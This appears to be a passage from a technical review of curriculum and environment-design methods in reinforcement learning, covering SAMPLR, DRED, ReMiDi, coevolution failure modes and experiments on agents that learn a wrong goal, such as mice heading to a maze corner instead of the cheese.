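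Their method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the curriculum add ice but corrects what the agent learns from it:

1. Level replay chooses a track, including its ice.
2. At each step, the algorithm calculates how icy the rest of the track is likely to be, using the target distribution and the tiles the car has already passed.
3. It copies the car's exact state into a second simulator and redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles at those odds.
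4. The agent trains on the reward and the next state from the second simulator, while the car continues along the original track.

The chance of ice on a tile has a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with a mean of 1/16. If 8 of the first 20 tiles are icy, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 27), and the expected share of ice on the remaining tiles rises to 1/4. The agent therefore learns to drive carefully after encountering a lot of ice, and normally otherwise.

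The table shows average returns over ten runs on Formula One tracks that the agents had not trained on. "True odds" means level replay with the ice always drawn from the target distribution.

| Icy tiles | Domain randomisation | Level replay | Level replay, true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
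| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched the best method on the target distribution and did much better at 40% and 60% ice. In the target distribution, only about one track in 2,100 has an ice probability above 40%, so this improvement would hardly change an average over random tracks.

Level replay without the correction did worst in every row because it gave the agent less ice than domain randomisation did, not because it made the agent too cautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret tends to be larger on tracks without ice, where high returns are possible. Searching for high regret should have found the rare icy cases, but here it made them less frequent.

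SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any state and a developer who knows the true odds of the hidden parameters. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes the first requirement as reasonable but the second as rarely practical. In its cave example, no single parameter makes vegetation grow near the exit, because that depends on the length of the path from each tile to the exit. A developer may have some example caves but no formula.

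### Loss and memorised levels

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) study this harder case, in which the developer has a limited set of levels from the target distribution and wants to generate more. They first ask why sampling by value loss helps an agent generalise even without adding new levels.

Very low loss can be a sign of memorisation. Two levels may look the same at first but lead to different returns. The agent can predict both returns exactly only if it recognises which level it is in, perhaps from an irrelevant detail of the background. A curriculum that avoids low-loss levels therefore gives the agent less practice on levels it has begun to memorise.

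To test this, they trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with five runs per method, and then trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from the agent's internal representation. The classifier was right 49% of the time after uniform sampling and 35% after sampling by value loss, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Sampling by value loss also raised scores on held-out levels by 30% on average. A third method favoured levels that were hard for the classifier to identify. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 19%, but held-out scores were slightly lower than with uniform sampling. Reducing memorisation is therefore not enough to raise held-out scores if the agent also learns less about the game.

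Memorisation also exposes a weakness in the minimax regret guarantee. An agent that has memorised the best route through every training level has zero regret on all of them, so it satisfies the guarantee even if it fails on a new level. An agent with a general rule, such as following the blue tiles to the goal, may have higher regret because it misses a shortcut in one training level.

In three of the 16 games, sampling by value loss lowered scores on the training levels without improving held-out scores. Garcin and colleagues examined one of these games, Miner, with larger training sets. With uniform sampling, adding levels narrowed the generalisation gap by raising held-out scores, whereas with value-loss sampling the gap narrowed because scores on the training levels fell. The agent still did well when the levels were weighted as in its curriculum, but that weighting had drifted too far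 from the original one.

The generalisation gap can't detect this problem, so the paper proposes a second measure, the shift gap. This is the agent's average return on the levels its curriculum selects minus its average return on the original training levels, weighted equally. A large shift gap means the agent has learned to do well on something other than the target distribution.

### Drift from the target distribution

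Garcin and colleagues then built a grid-world version of the cave, with moss as the vegetation. The agent sees only a few tiles around it, so it should search where there is more moss. They used 512 levels for training and held out 2,048 from the same distribution. They also made 448 edge cases with two to five times less moss than usual, and half of these also had two to five times more lava. Another 216 levels had nine times the usual area.

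Their method, data-regularised environment design (DRED), generates new levels that resemble the original ones:

1. A generative model learns to compress the 512 levels into short lists of numbers and to reconstruct levels from them.
2. The algorithm picks two original levels, finds points between their lists, and turns these points into new levels.
3. It runs the agent on each new level without training. The level joins the buffer if the agent solves it at least once and its value loss is high enough.
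4. The agent trains on levels from the buffer. At first these are all original levels, and the share open to generated ones rises steadily during training.

DRED with edits is a variant of DRED that replaces the generative model with ACCEL's random edits. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Original levels | Held-out levels | Edge cases | Large levels | Shift gap |
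|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 100 | 95 | 87 | 46 | 0.00 |
| DRED with edits | 98 | 89 | 80 | 34 | −0.08 |
| Level replay, original levels only | 100 | 79 | 45 | 10 | −0.07 |
| Uniform sampling, original levels only | 99 | 77 | 40 | 13 | 0 |
| ACCEL, starting from the original levels | 66 | 57 | 41 | 13 | 0.25 |
| Domain randomisation | 48 | 49 | 46 | 16 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | 34 | 36 | 31 | 6 | 0.66 |
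| Level replay, random levels | 28 | 29 | 19 | 2 | 0.18 |

Agents trained by uniform sampling from only 512 levels solved more than twice as many held-out levels as ACCEL's agents, even though ACCEL could in principle produce any layout in the simulator. ACCEL's agents had learned to do well on the levels that ACCEL selected, but not on the original ones. Their average return was 0.27 on the original levels, and the shift gap of 0.66 implies a return of about 0.93 on the selected levels. Taken alone, their generalisation gap of −0.02 would look excellent.

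ACCEL also did worse than uniform sampling on the edge cases. Levels that are rare in the target distribution still follow its rules, but a search through all possible layouts mostly finds levels that break them.

The best evidence on how to prevent drift comes from the two versions that combine ACCEL's edits with the original levels. They differ only in whether they keep generated levels rare early in training. The version that does solved 89% of the held-out levels, and the other solved 57%. The second version's results varied widely between runs, but the difference is large. Starting the search from good levels did not prevent drift, because repeated edits soon changed them too much. DRED's own generative model did better than the edits, but its lead on held-out levels was not statistically significant.

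Garcin and colleagues designed this task so that drift would be harmful, and ACCEL had no information about the target distribution beyond the simulator. In an ordinary maze task, where the developer wants the agent to solve every solvable layout, the same drift would do little harm. Most practical simulators are probably more like the cave task, since they can produce many situations that never occur in use.

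### Levels that use up the training

Hidden information can also cause a generator to abandon most of the level space. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a simulator with two kinds of level. In a T-maze, the agent must turn left or right without seeing the goal, and it earns 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. In an ordinary maze, it earns up to 0.9 for reaching the goal.

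In a T-maze, as in the mazes with two identical doors, the agent can only guess. Its regret on T-mazes therefore stays at 1, while its regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, even if it never solves the maze. A generator that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, and an agent that fails every ordinary maze can still be following a minimax regret policy.

A search for high loss would stall in the same way. In a T-maze, the agent correctly predicts 0 and then receives 1 or −1, so its squared error is always 1. In an ordinary maze, a prediction between 0 and 0.9 can't have a squared error above 0.81. Learnability doesn't help either, because it is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time, such as T-mazes.

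Beukman and colleagues' remedy is called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions):

1. Run level replay with regret as the score for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Start a new buffer, and reject any level that the agent can't tell apart from one in an earlier buffer at any point in the episode.
3. Train on the new buffer, but update the agent only on the parts of each episode that it can tell apart from the earlier levels.
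4. Repeat with further buffers.

The T-mazes fill the first buffer. The second buffer excludes them because they all look alike to the agent, and it fills with ordinary mazes instead. The third step is meant to preserve what the agent does in T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if every round reaches an equilibrium, the agent's regret on earlier levels stays the same and its worst regret on the remaining levels never increases.

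The experiments used ten runs per method and gave level replay the true regret or a close substitute, so poor estimates can't explain the results. Level replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did badly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other mazes and did better. In another game, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Some levels showed the agent which lever was correct and gave a reward of 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. Other levels hid the answer and gave 10 or −10. Guessing on the hidden levels leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret on the visible ones can't exceed 2. Level replay therefore trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, and its agents failed on the visible ones. ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever on the visible levels and did as well as level replay's agents on the hidden ones.

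The last test used four simulated robots. In some levels a robot had to walk while the simulator distorted its movements, and in others it had to guess an arbitrary action for a very large reward or penalty. The table shows the average return on walking without distortion.

| Robot | Level replay | Low return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
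| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues designed the levels to cause it, and they note that it has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that existing estimates of regret are too inaccurate for the search to settle on the levels with the highest true regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

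ReMiDi also requires checking whether the agent could have had the same observations in an earlier level. This is easy in a small deterministic simulator but would require a learned model in a more complex one. SAMPLR can't replace ReMiDi because it assumes that every target level still has some chance of being generated, and a regret-maximising generator may never produce ordinary mazes.

### Coverage lost over time

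A generator and an agent that adapt to each other can also lose coverage they once had. Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied such systems since the 1990s as competitive coevolution, in which two populations evolve against each other.

The best-known early success is *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). Hillis was looking for short sorting networks, which sort a list by comparing and exchanging elements in a fixed order. The shortest known network for 16 elements needed 60 exchanges. Hillis evolved 65,536 networks on a grid and scored them on random test lists, but most of the tests soon became too easy to distinguish good networks from better ones. The population also tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, and the best network had 65 exchanges.

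Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and its fitness was the number of its lists that the network at the same grid position failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, and the networks had to change. These runs kept improving after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 exchanges. This compares best results, and all networks started with 32 exchanges from known solutions, but Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster.

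The networks correspond to the agent and the tests to its training levels. Later researchers found that such contests often go wrong:

- Overspecialisation: one side adapts to a few of its opponents and neglects the rest.
- Forgetting: it loses the ability to beat an opponent that it used to beat.
- Cycling: both sides repeat the same series of strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and make no lasting progress.
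- Disengagement: one side becomes so much stronger that every contest has the same result, and selection has nothing to work with.

*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists all four. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) adds that disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one side.

A level generator can overspecialise within a few generations. Suppose half of a population of 50 levels exposes one weakness of the agent, with a loss of 0.8, and the other half exposes a second weakness, with a loss of 0.6. To fill each place in the next generation, the algorithm draws two levels at random and copies the one with the higher loss. A place goes to the second kind only if both draws are of that kind, so the expected number of such levels falls from 25 to 12.5, then to 3.1, then to 0.2. The agent still has the second weakness, but the population probably no longer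 contains any levels that expose it. When the agent masters the first kind, mutation has to find the second kind again.

Once the agent masters a kind of level, its loss there is low, so the generator stops producing such levels. The network's weights keep changing as the agent trains on other levels, and it may forget how to solve the earlier kind. Its loss on that kind would then rise again, but the generator can't detect this without running the agent on such a level.

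Level replay's changing choice of fruit is an example of cycling, which is hard to notice because each side keeps improving against its current opponent. To avoid mistaking this improvement for general progress, the 2019 paper *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* also tests simulated predators and prey against opponents from other generations. With the standard algorithm, predators made general progress until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000.

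### When the opponent is too strong

*Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) demonstrates disengagement with two populations of 25 strings, each 100 bits long. In every contest, the string with more ones wins. Mutations in one population, the parasites, produce a one 75% of the time, while mutations in the other, the hosts, produce ones and zeros equally often. In a typical run, the parasites soon won every contest. All hosts then had the same fitness, as did all parasites, so selection stopped and both populations drifted back towards what mutation alone would produce. This happened twice in the run, the second time for about 250 generations.

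Their remedy is to give the highest fitness to parasites that sometimes lose. If x is a parasite's share of wins divided by that of the best parasite, its fitness is

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

A parasite's fitness is highest when x, its win rate relative to the best parasite's, equals λ. Parasites therefore do best by winning as often as possible when λ = 1, and by winning three quarters as often as the best one when λ = 0.75. In the example run, λ = 0.75 kept the populations engaged throughout and produced better strings on both sides. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggests that the same remedy can help with sorting networks.

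With λ = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x). If the best parasite always wins, this is four times learnability, so the idea behind Sampling for Learnability has a precedent in coevolution. Cartlidge and Bullock also found that as λ gets lower, the populations tend to settle at a mediocre level because the parasites no longer challenge the hosts enough. A generator that always aims for a success rate of one half could have the same problem, although Rutherford and colleagues' agents did well on their hardest levels.

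Loss gives some protection against disengagement. It falls to zero on levels where the agent predicts failure, so the generator moves on to other levels. But if the agent comes to predict failure on every level in the population, a loss-based search also drifts at random.

### Mixing, diversity and replay

The simplest remedy is to mix in levels from the target distribution. If they make up 20% of training, every kind of level keeps at least a fifth of its natural frequency, so none disappears. However, rare kinds remain rare, and a small share doesn't correct the odds of hidden parameters. In the hidden-goal example, if the generator puts all its own goals on the right, at least 56% of training must come from the target distribution to make going left the better choice.

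Experiments with mixing seem to conflict. Mixing helped in the moss and lava task, but Green and colleagues' mixed schedule did worse than either pure one, and Jiang and colleagues got better results in 2021 when they stopped training on random levels. This is partly because "random" can mean different things. Garcin and colleagues mixed in examples from the target distribution, while the 2021 experiment used arbitrary layouts that the agent had little need to learn. That difference doesn't explain the tower-defence result, because its random maps came from the test distribution, but that result is from a single run.

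Diversity terms keep several weaknesses in the population at once. Resource sharing, for example, divides the reward for exposing a weakness among all the levels that expose it. In the population of 50, sharing would balance the two kinds at about 29 and 21 levels, where the reward per level is roughly equal (0.8/29 ≈ 0.6/21), so neither kind disappears. But the algorithm has to tell which levels expose the same weakness, and differences in layout are a poor guide. Rewarding diversity alone may also favour strange levels that never occur in the target distribution.

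Diversity does not prevent every problem, either. Cartlidge and Bullock compared resource sharing with their own remedy in a game where hosts try to match parasites' strings. They conclude that sharing tends to produce a stable mixture of mediocre specialists instead of one good generalist. Another option is to keep populations separate. Hillis's networks bred only with their neighbours on the grid, and *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being recommender systems* (2022) describes a newer method that periodically evolves sub-populations separately and brings back individuals that do well in several of them.

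Replay addresses forgetting, as does the hall of fame, an archive of past opponents that coevolution researchers introduced in 1997. A level buffer is less permanent than that archive. In prioritised level replay, a new level with a higher score can replace the stored level that is least likely to be replayed, which is often one the agent has mastered and played recently. The algorithm can therefore discard the levels that would reveal forgetting. It also gives more weight to levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, which helps, but slowly. If that rule governs 10% of replays and the buffer holds 4,000 levels, it selects each level once in 40,000 replays on average.

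A developer could instead keep a separate archive with a few levels for each kind of failure the search has found, and regularly test the agent on them without training it. With 200 levels and 20 episodes each, a check takes 4,000 episodes. Only the levels where the success rate has fallen need to go back into training.

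## Finding levels where an agent pursues the wrong goal

An agent may fail a level because it lacks a skill or because it uses the skill to pursue the wrong goal, and an archive of failed levels doesn't show which. Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner of almost every training maze. The mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, and both would earn nearly the same return. If it has learned to go to the corner, then when the cheese is somewhere else, it will navigate skilfully past the cheese to the empty corner.

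Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that it can happen even when the developer specifies the reward correctly. The mouse's reward is correct in every maze, but the two goals lead to different behaviour in very few of the training mazes.

### Missing skills and wrong goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a version of the platform game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested it with the coin placed at random. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. As an example of a missing capability, they use an agent that receives images with altered contrast.

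Both kinds of failure produce a low return. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path through a small grid. One is a mixture of agents that each head for some square, and the other is a mixture of policies with no goal. When an agent walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation becomes infeasible in larger environments, but a developer who suspects a particular wrong goal can instead measure how often the agent achieves it.

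### Why the loss can stay low

When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse with the wrong goal still acts correctly and predicts its return accurately. The table shows what happens when a generator moves the cheese, with discounting ignored.

| Situation | Predicted return | Actual return | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse expects success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
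| Cheese elsewhere, mouse expects failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse goes to it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is high only while the mouse still expects to succeed, and even then the average loss hardly changes if such mazes are rare. Once the mouse learns to expect failure, the maze becomes another level D. Positive value loss and learnability are zero in all four situations.

Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun agent's value function on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that an agent that reaches the end and finds no coin there would at first predict a high return, so its value error should be large.

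However, the value function is only a rough guide to the policy's goal. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, its predicted return was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept going all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, and the value function to assign high value to the wall.

### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examine which training objectives rule out a wrong goal. They classify levels by comparing the intended goal with a proxy goal, such as going to the corner:

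- On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- On a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best intended return by more than C.

Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing. A maze is also non-distinguishing if walls completely block off the cheese, because no policy can get any reward.

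Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β be their share in deployment. The wrong goal is most likely to go unnoticed when α is close to 0, and does the most harm when β is close to 1.

### What the two theorems say

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so both theorems concern policies within a small distance ε of it. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem is about maximising average return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average training return but fully pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where it falls short of the best intended return by more than βC. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere is an example. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss of return in training is at most α. With α = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a mouse following this policy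 loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.9 in deployment.

This proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. That depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

The second theorem, on minimax regret, applies to any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Such a policy's return is within ε of the best on every distribution of levels from the level space. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally on all levels, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, and so on any average of levels. A mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret close to 1 on some mazes, so its worst-case regret is too high to meet the theorem's condition.

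Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be one of these approximate minimax regret policies. Other training methods can also find such a policy, but it will belong to the same set.

The proof is short because the objective already covers every level. The hard part is finding the levels with the highest regret. If the generator's choice falls δ short of the maximum regret, the bound grows from ε to ε + δ. A generator that can only put the cheese in the corner finds a regret of 0 when the maximum is 1, so δ is 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

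Hidden information also weakens the guarantee. If the level space includes the mazes with two identical doors, a mouse can ignore visible cheese half the time without raising its worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues developed for such cases.

### Three mazes with a misleading goal

To test the theorems, the researchers built three environments on a 13 by 13 grid, where each cell had a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent could see the whole maze and had 128 steps. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels across training runs, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what share domain randomisation needed for the agent to learn the intended goal.

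| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

Lack of skill does not explain why the agents failed, because they did well on non-distinguishing levels and their scores for the proxy goal rose where their scores for the intended goal fell.

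The agents had also encountered many levels that contradicted the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, each agent trained for 200 million steps, with a new level every 128 steps, or about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomisation supplied about 15,600 of them, and the mouse still learned to go to the corner. An agent can therefore fail to learn a case it has met thousands of times if that case makes up too small a share of its training.

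The regret-based methods were ACCEL and a form of prioritised level replay that doesn't train on new random levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced mice that went to the cheese when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, and some methods did so at lower percentages.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran each method with two versions of regret. One estimated regret as the highest return ever achieved on the level minus the agent's current average. The other used a program to calculate the best possible return exactly. ACCEL with exact regret did best, and was robust in all three environments at every share down to one in 100,000.

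### How much the search amplified rare levels

All but one of the regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did. These levels made up a smaller share of the selections as they became rarer in the underlying distribution, and most methods eventually failed.

Under domain randomisation, the mouse needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of its training. If it needs the same share under the other methods, those that succeeded when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing raised the share roughly tenfold. ACCEL with exact regret would have had to raise it about 10,000-fold when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. At that rate, ACCEL would draw about 16 distinguishing mazes in a full run of Cheese in the Corner, so nearly all the other distinguishing mazes it trained on had to be edited copies.

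Scoring levels takes extra computation, and the regret-based runs took about twice as long as those using domain randomisation. To test whether more training would have helped domain randomisation just as much, the researchers extended its runs in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. When one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the wrong goal. When distinguishing levels were rarer, domain randomisation still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps.

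This comparison favours regret, but the thresholds depend on the design of the environments. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observations encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, which made the dish easier to learn. When each was encoded once, all methods were somewhat robust even with few distinguishing levels. The extra copies made domain randomisation much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% in the table is therefore not a general safety margin. In Langosco and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's choice of goal.

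### When estimated regret points the wrong way

The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret. There, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when there are three keys and ten chests, but when there are ten keys and three chests, it wastes time on keys the agent can't use. With a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 50 steps lowers a chest's value by only 5%, so hoarding keys probably reduces the agent's reward mainly because the episode ends before the agent has opened the chests.

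The estimate can miss this failure because it relies on the agent's own best result. Suppose an agent has always opened one of three chests on a distinguishing level. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0 because it has never done better. On an ordinary level, the agent might once have opened three chests but now open two on average. The estimate there is 1, so the search ranks the ordinary level higher.

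In the cheese mazes, a mouse can run into the cheese by accident, and one success is enough to raise the estimate. Opening several chests by accident is much less likely when chests are scarce. ACCEL suffered more than level replay, probably because its edits multiplied the wrongly selected levels, so a stronger search needs a more reliable score.

Using low return instead would not have solved the problem. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most of the settings they tested, compared with 18% of random mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on non-distinguishing levels.

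### Edits that can move the cheese

In the main experiments, ACCEL made 12 edits to each level. These edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting position, but not the cheese's position. ACCEL could therefore make variants of a maze that already had its cheese in an unusual place, but it could not create the first such maze by editing.

The appendix compares this with three other ways of editing:

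- **Constant:** One of the 12 edits redraws the cheese's position at the odds of the training distribution.
- **Binomial:** Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of doing so.
- **Unrestricted:** One of the 12 edits moves the cheese to a random position.

With unrestricted edits, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and could prevent the wrong goal even when the training distribution contained no such levels. This worked with both exact and estimated regret. Distinguishing levels were easy to find because moving the cheese at random almost always takes it out of the corner. It would be harder to separate two goals that lead to different behaviour only after several coordinated changes, as in the maze where the door matters only once every other gap is closed.

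Constant edits did worse than the original edits, and binomial edits fell between the two. If one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, a constant edit puts the cheese back in the corner 999 times out of 1,000, so the offspring of a distinguishing maze usually lose the feature that made it useful. Binomial edits leave the cheese where it is in about 35% of offspring. An evolutionary generator therefore needs mutations that can create the rare feature without usually destroying it.

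An agent may also learn too little from a distinguishing level that is close to the familiar ones. In another experiment, the cheese was always in a small region around the corner in the distinguishing mazes, but could be anywhere in the test mazes. The regret-based methods prevented the agent from pursuing the wrong goal in some cases, while domain randomisation did badly for every region size. Similarly, the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

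### When the reward is wrong

The theorems and experiments also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where the simulator stores the cheese's position. A learned reward model is most likely to make errors on unusual levels, which are the ones the generator selects.

Suppose a reward model rewards the mouse whenever it enters the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner has no measured regret in any maze, so searching for high-regret mazes won't reveal that it has the wrong goal. If the model instead misclassifies a yellow tile as cheese in one maze out of 10,000, a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese has high measured regret in that maze. The generator will produce more mazes like it, which will train the mouse to prefer yellow tiles.

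An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward model has low average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, 2025) proves that for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions that still allow high regret. A sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret, but the threshold depends on the data distribution. A developer who amplifies rare levels should therefore check the reward on a sample of the selected levels before training on them.

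### Which goals agents learn

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines which goals agents carry into unfamiliar mazes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach either one coloured shape or two in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. By assigning each object a single score, they could predict for 89.7% of held-out pairs which object an agent would choose more often. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between these objects.

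Shape influenced the choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a single comparison, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So a developer can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow, and needs levels that separate each plausible pair of features.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. This could be a problem for a curriculum that starts with a few simple levels, because the agent may keep a goal that only made sense in those levels. However, a distinguishing level gives the agent a reason to abandon its old preference, which the second stage of these experiments usually did not, since the old target was absent.

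An agent may also pursue more than one goal. Dorn found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of their mice on one maze with the cheese in 122 positions, and found that certain mice did badly when the cheese was in some positions although they reached it in others. A few successful tests with the cheese away from the corner would not have ruled out such failures.

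### What carries over from regret to loss

Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't use loss as a score, so their experiments don't show whether a loss-maximising generator would prevent an agent from pursuing the wrong goal. Their first theorem still supports searching for rare levels, because it concerns the weakness of training on a fixed distribution. Their results on editing also apply to any score that can be used to identify a distinguishing level once the generator has produced it.

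The minimax guarantee does not carry over, because minimising the worst loss doesn't force a mouse to change its goal if it correctly expects to fail.

The outcome probably depends on what the mouse learns first. When the generator first moves the cheese, the mouse predicts a reward at the corner, so its loss is high and the generator produces more mazes like this. If the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, as on level A, it can learn to go to the cheese. If it never does, the maze turns into a level D, and the generator moves on while the mouse still has the wrong goal. Rerunning the three environments with squared value error as the score would show which outcome is more common.

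Testing a trained agent with frozen weights avoids part of this problem, because the agent can't learn to expect failure during the search. If the search finds a maze with high loss, the developer can keep the walls fixed and move the cheese one cell at a time. A mouse that keeps going to the same corner has the wrong goal, while one that heads for the cheese but gets stuck lacks a skill.
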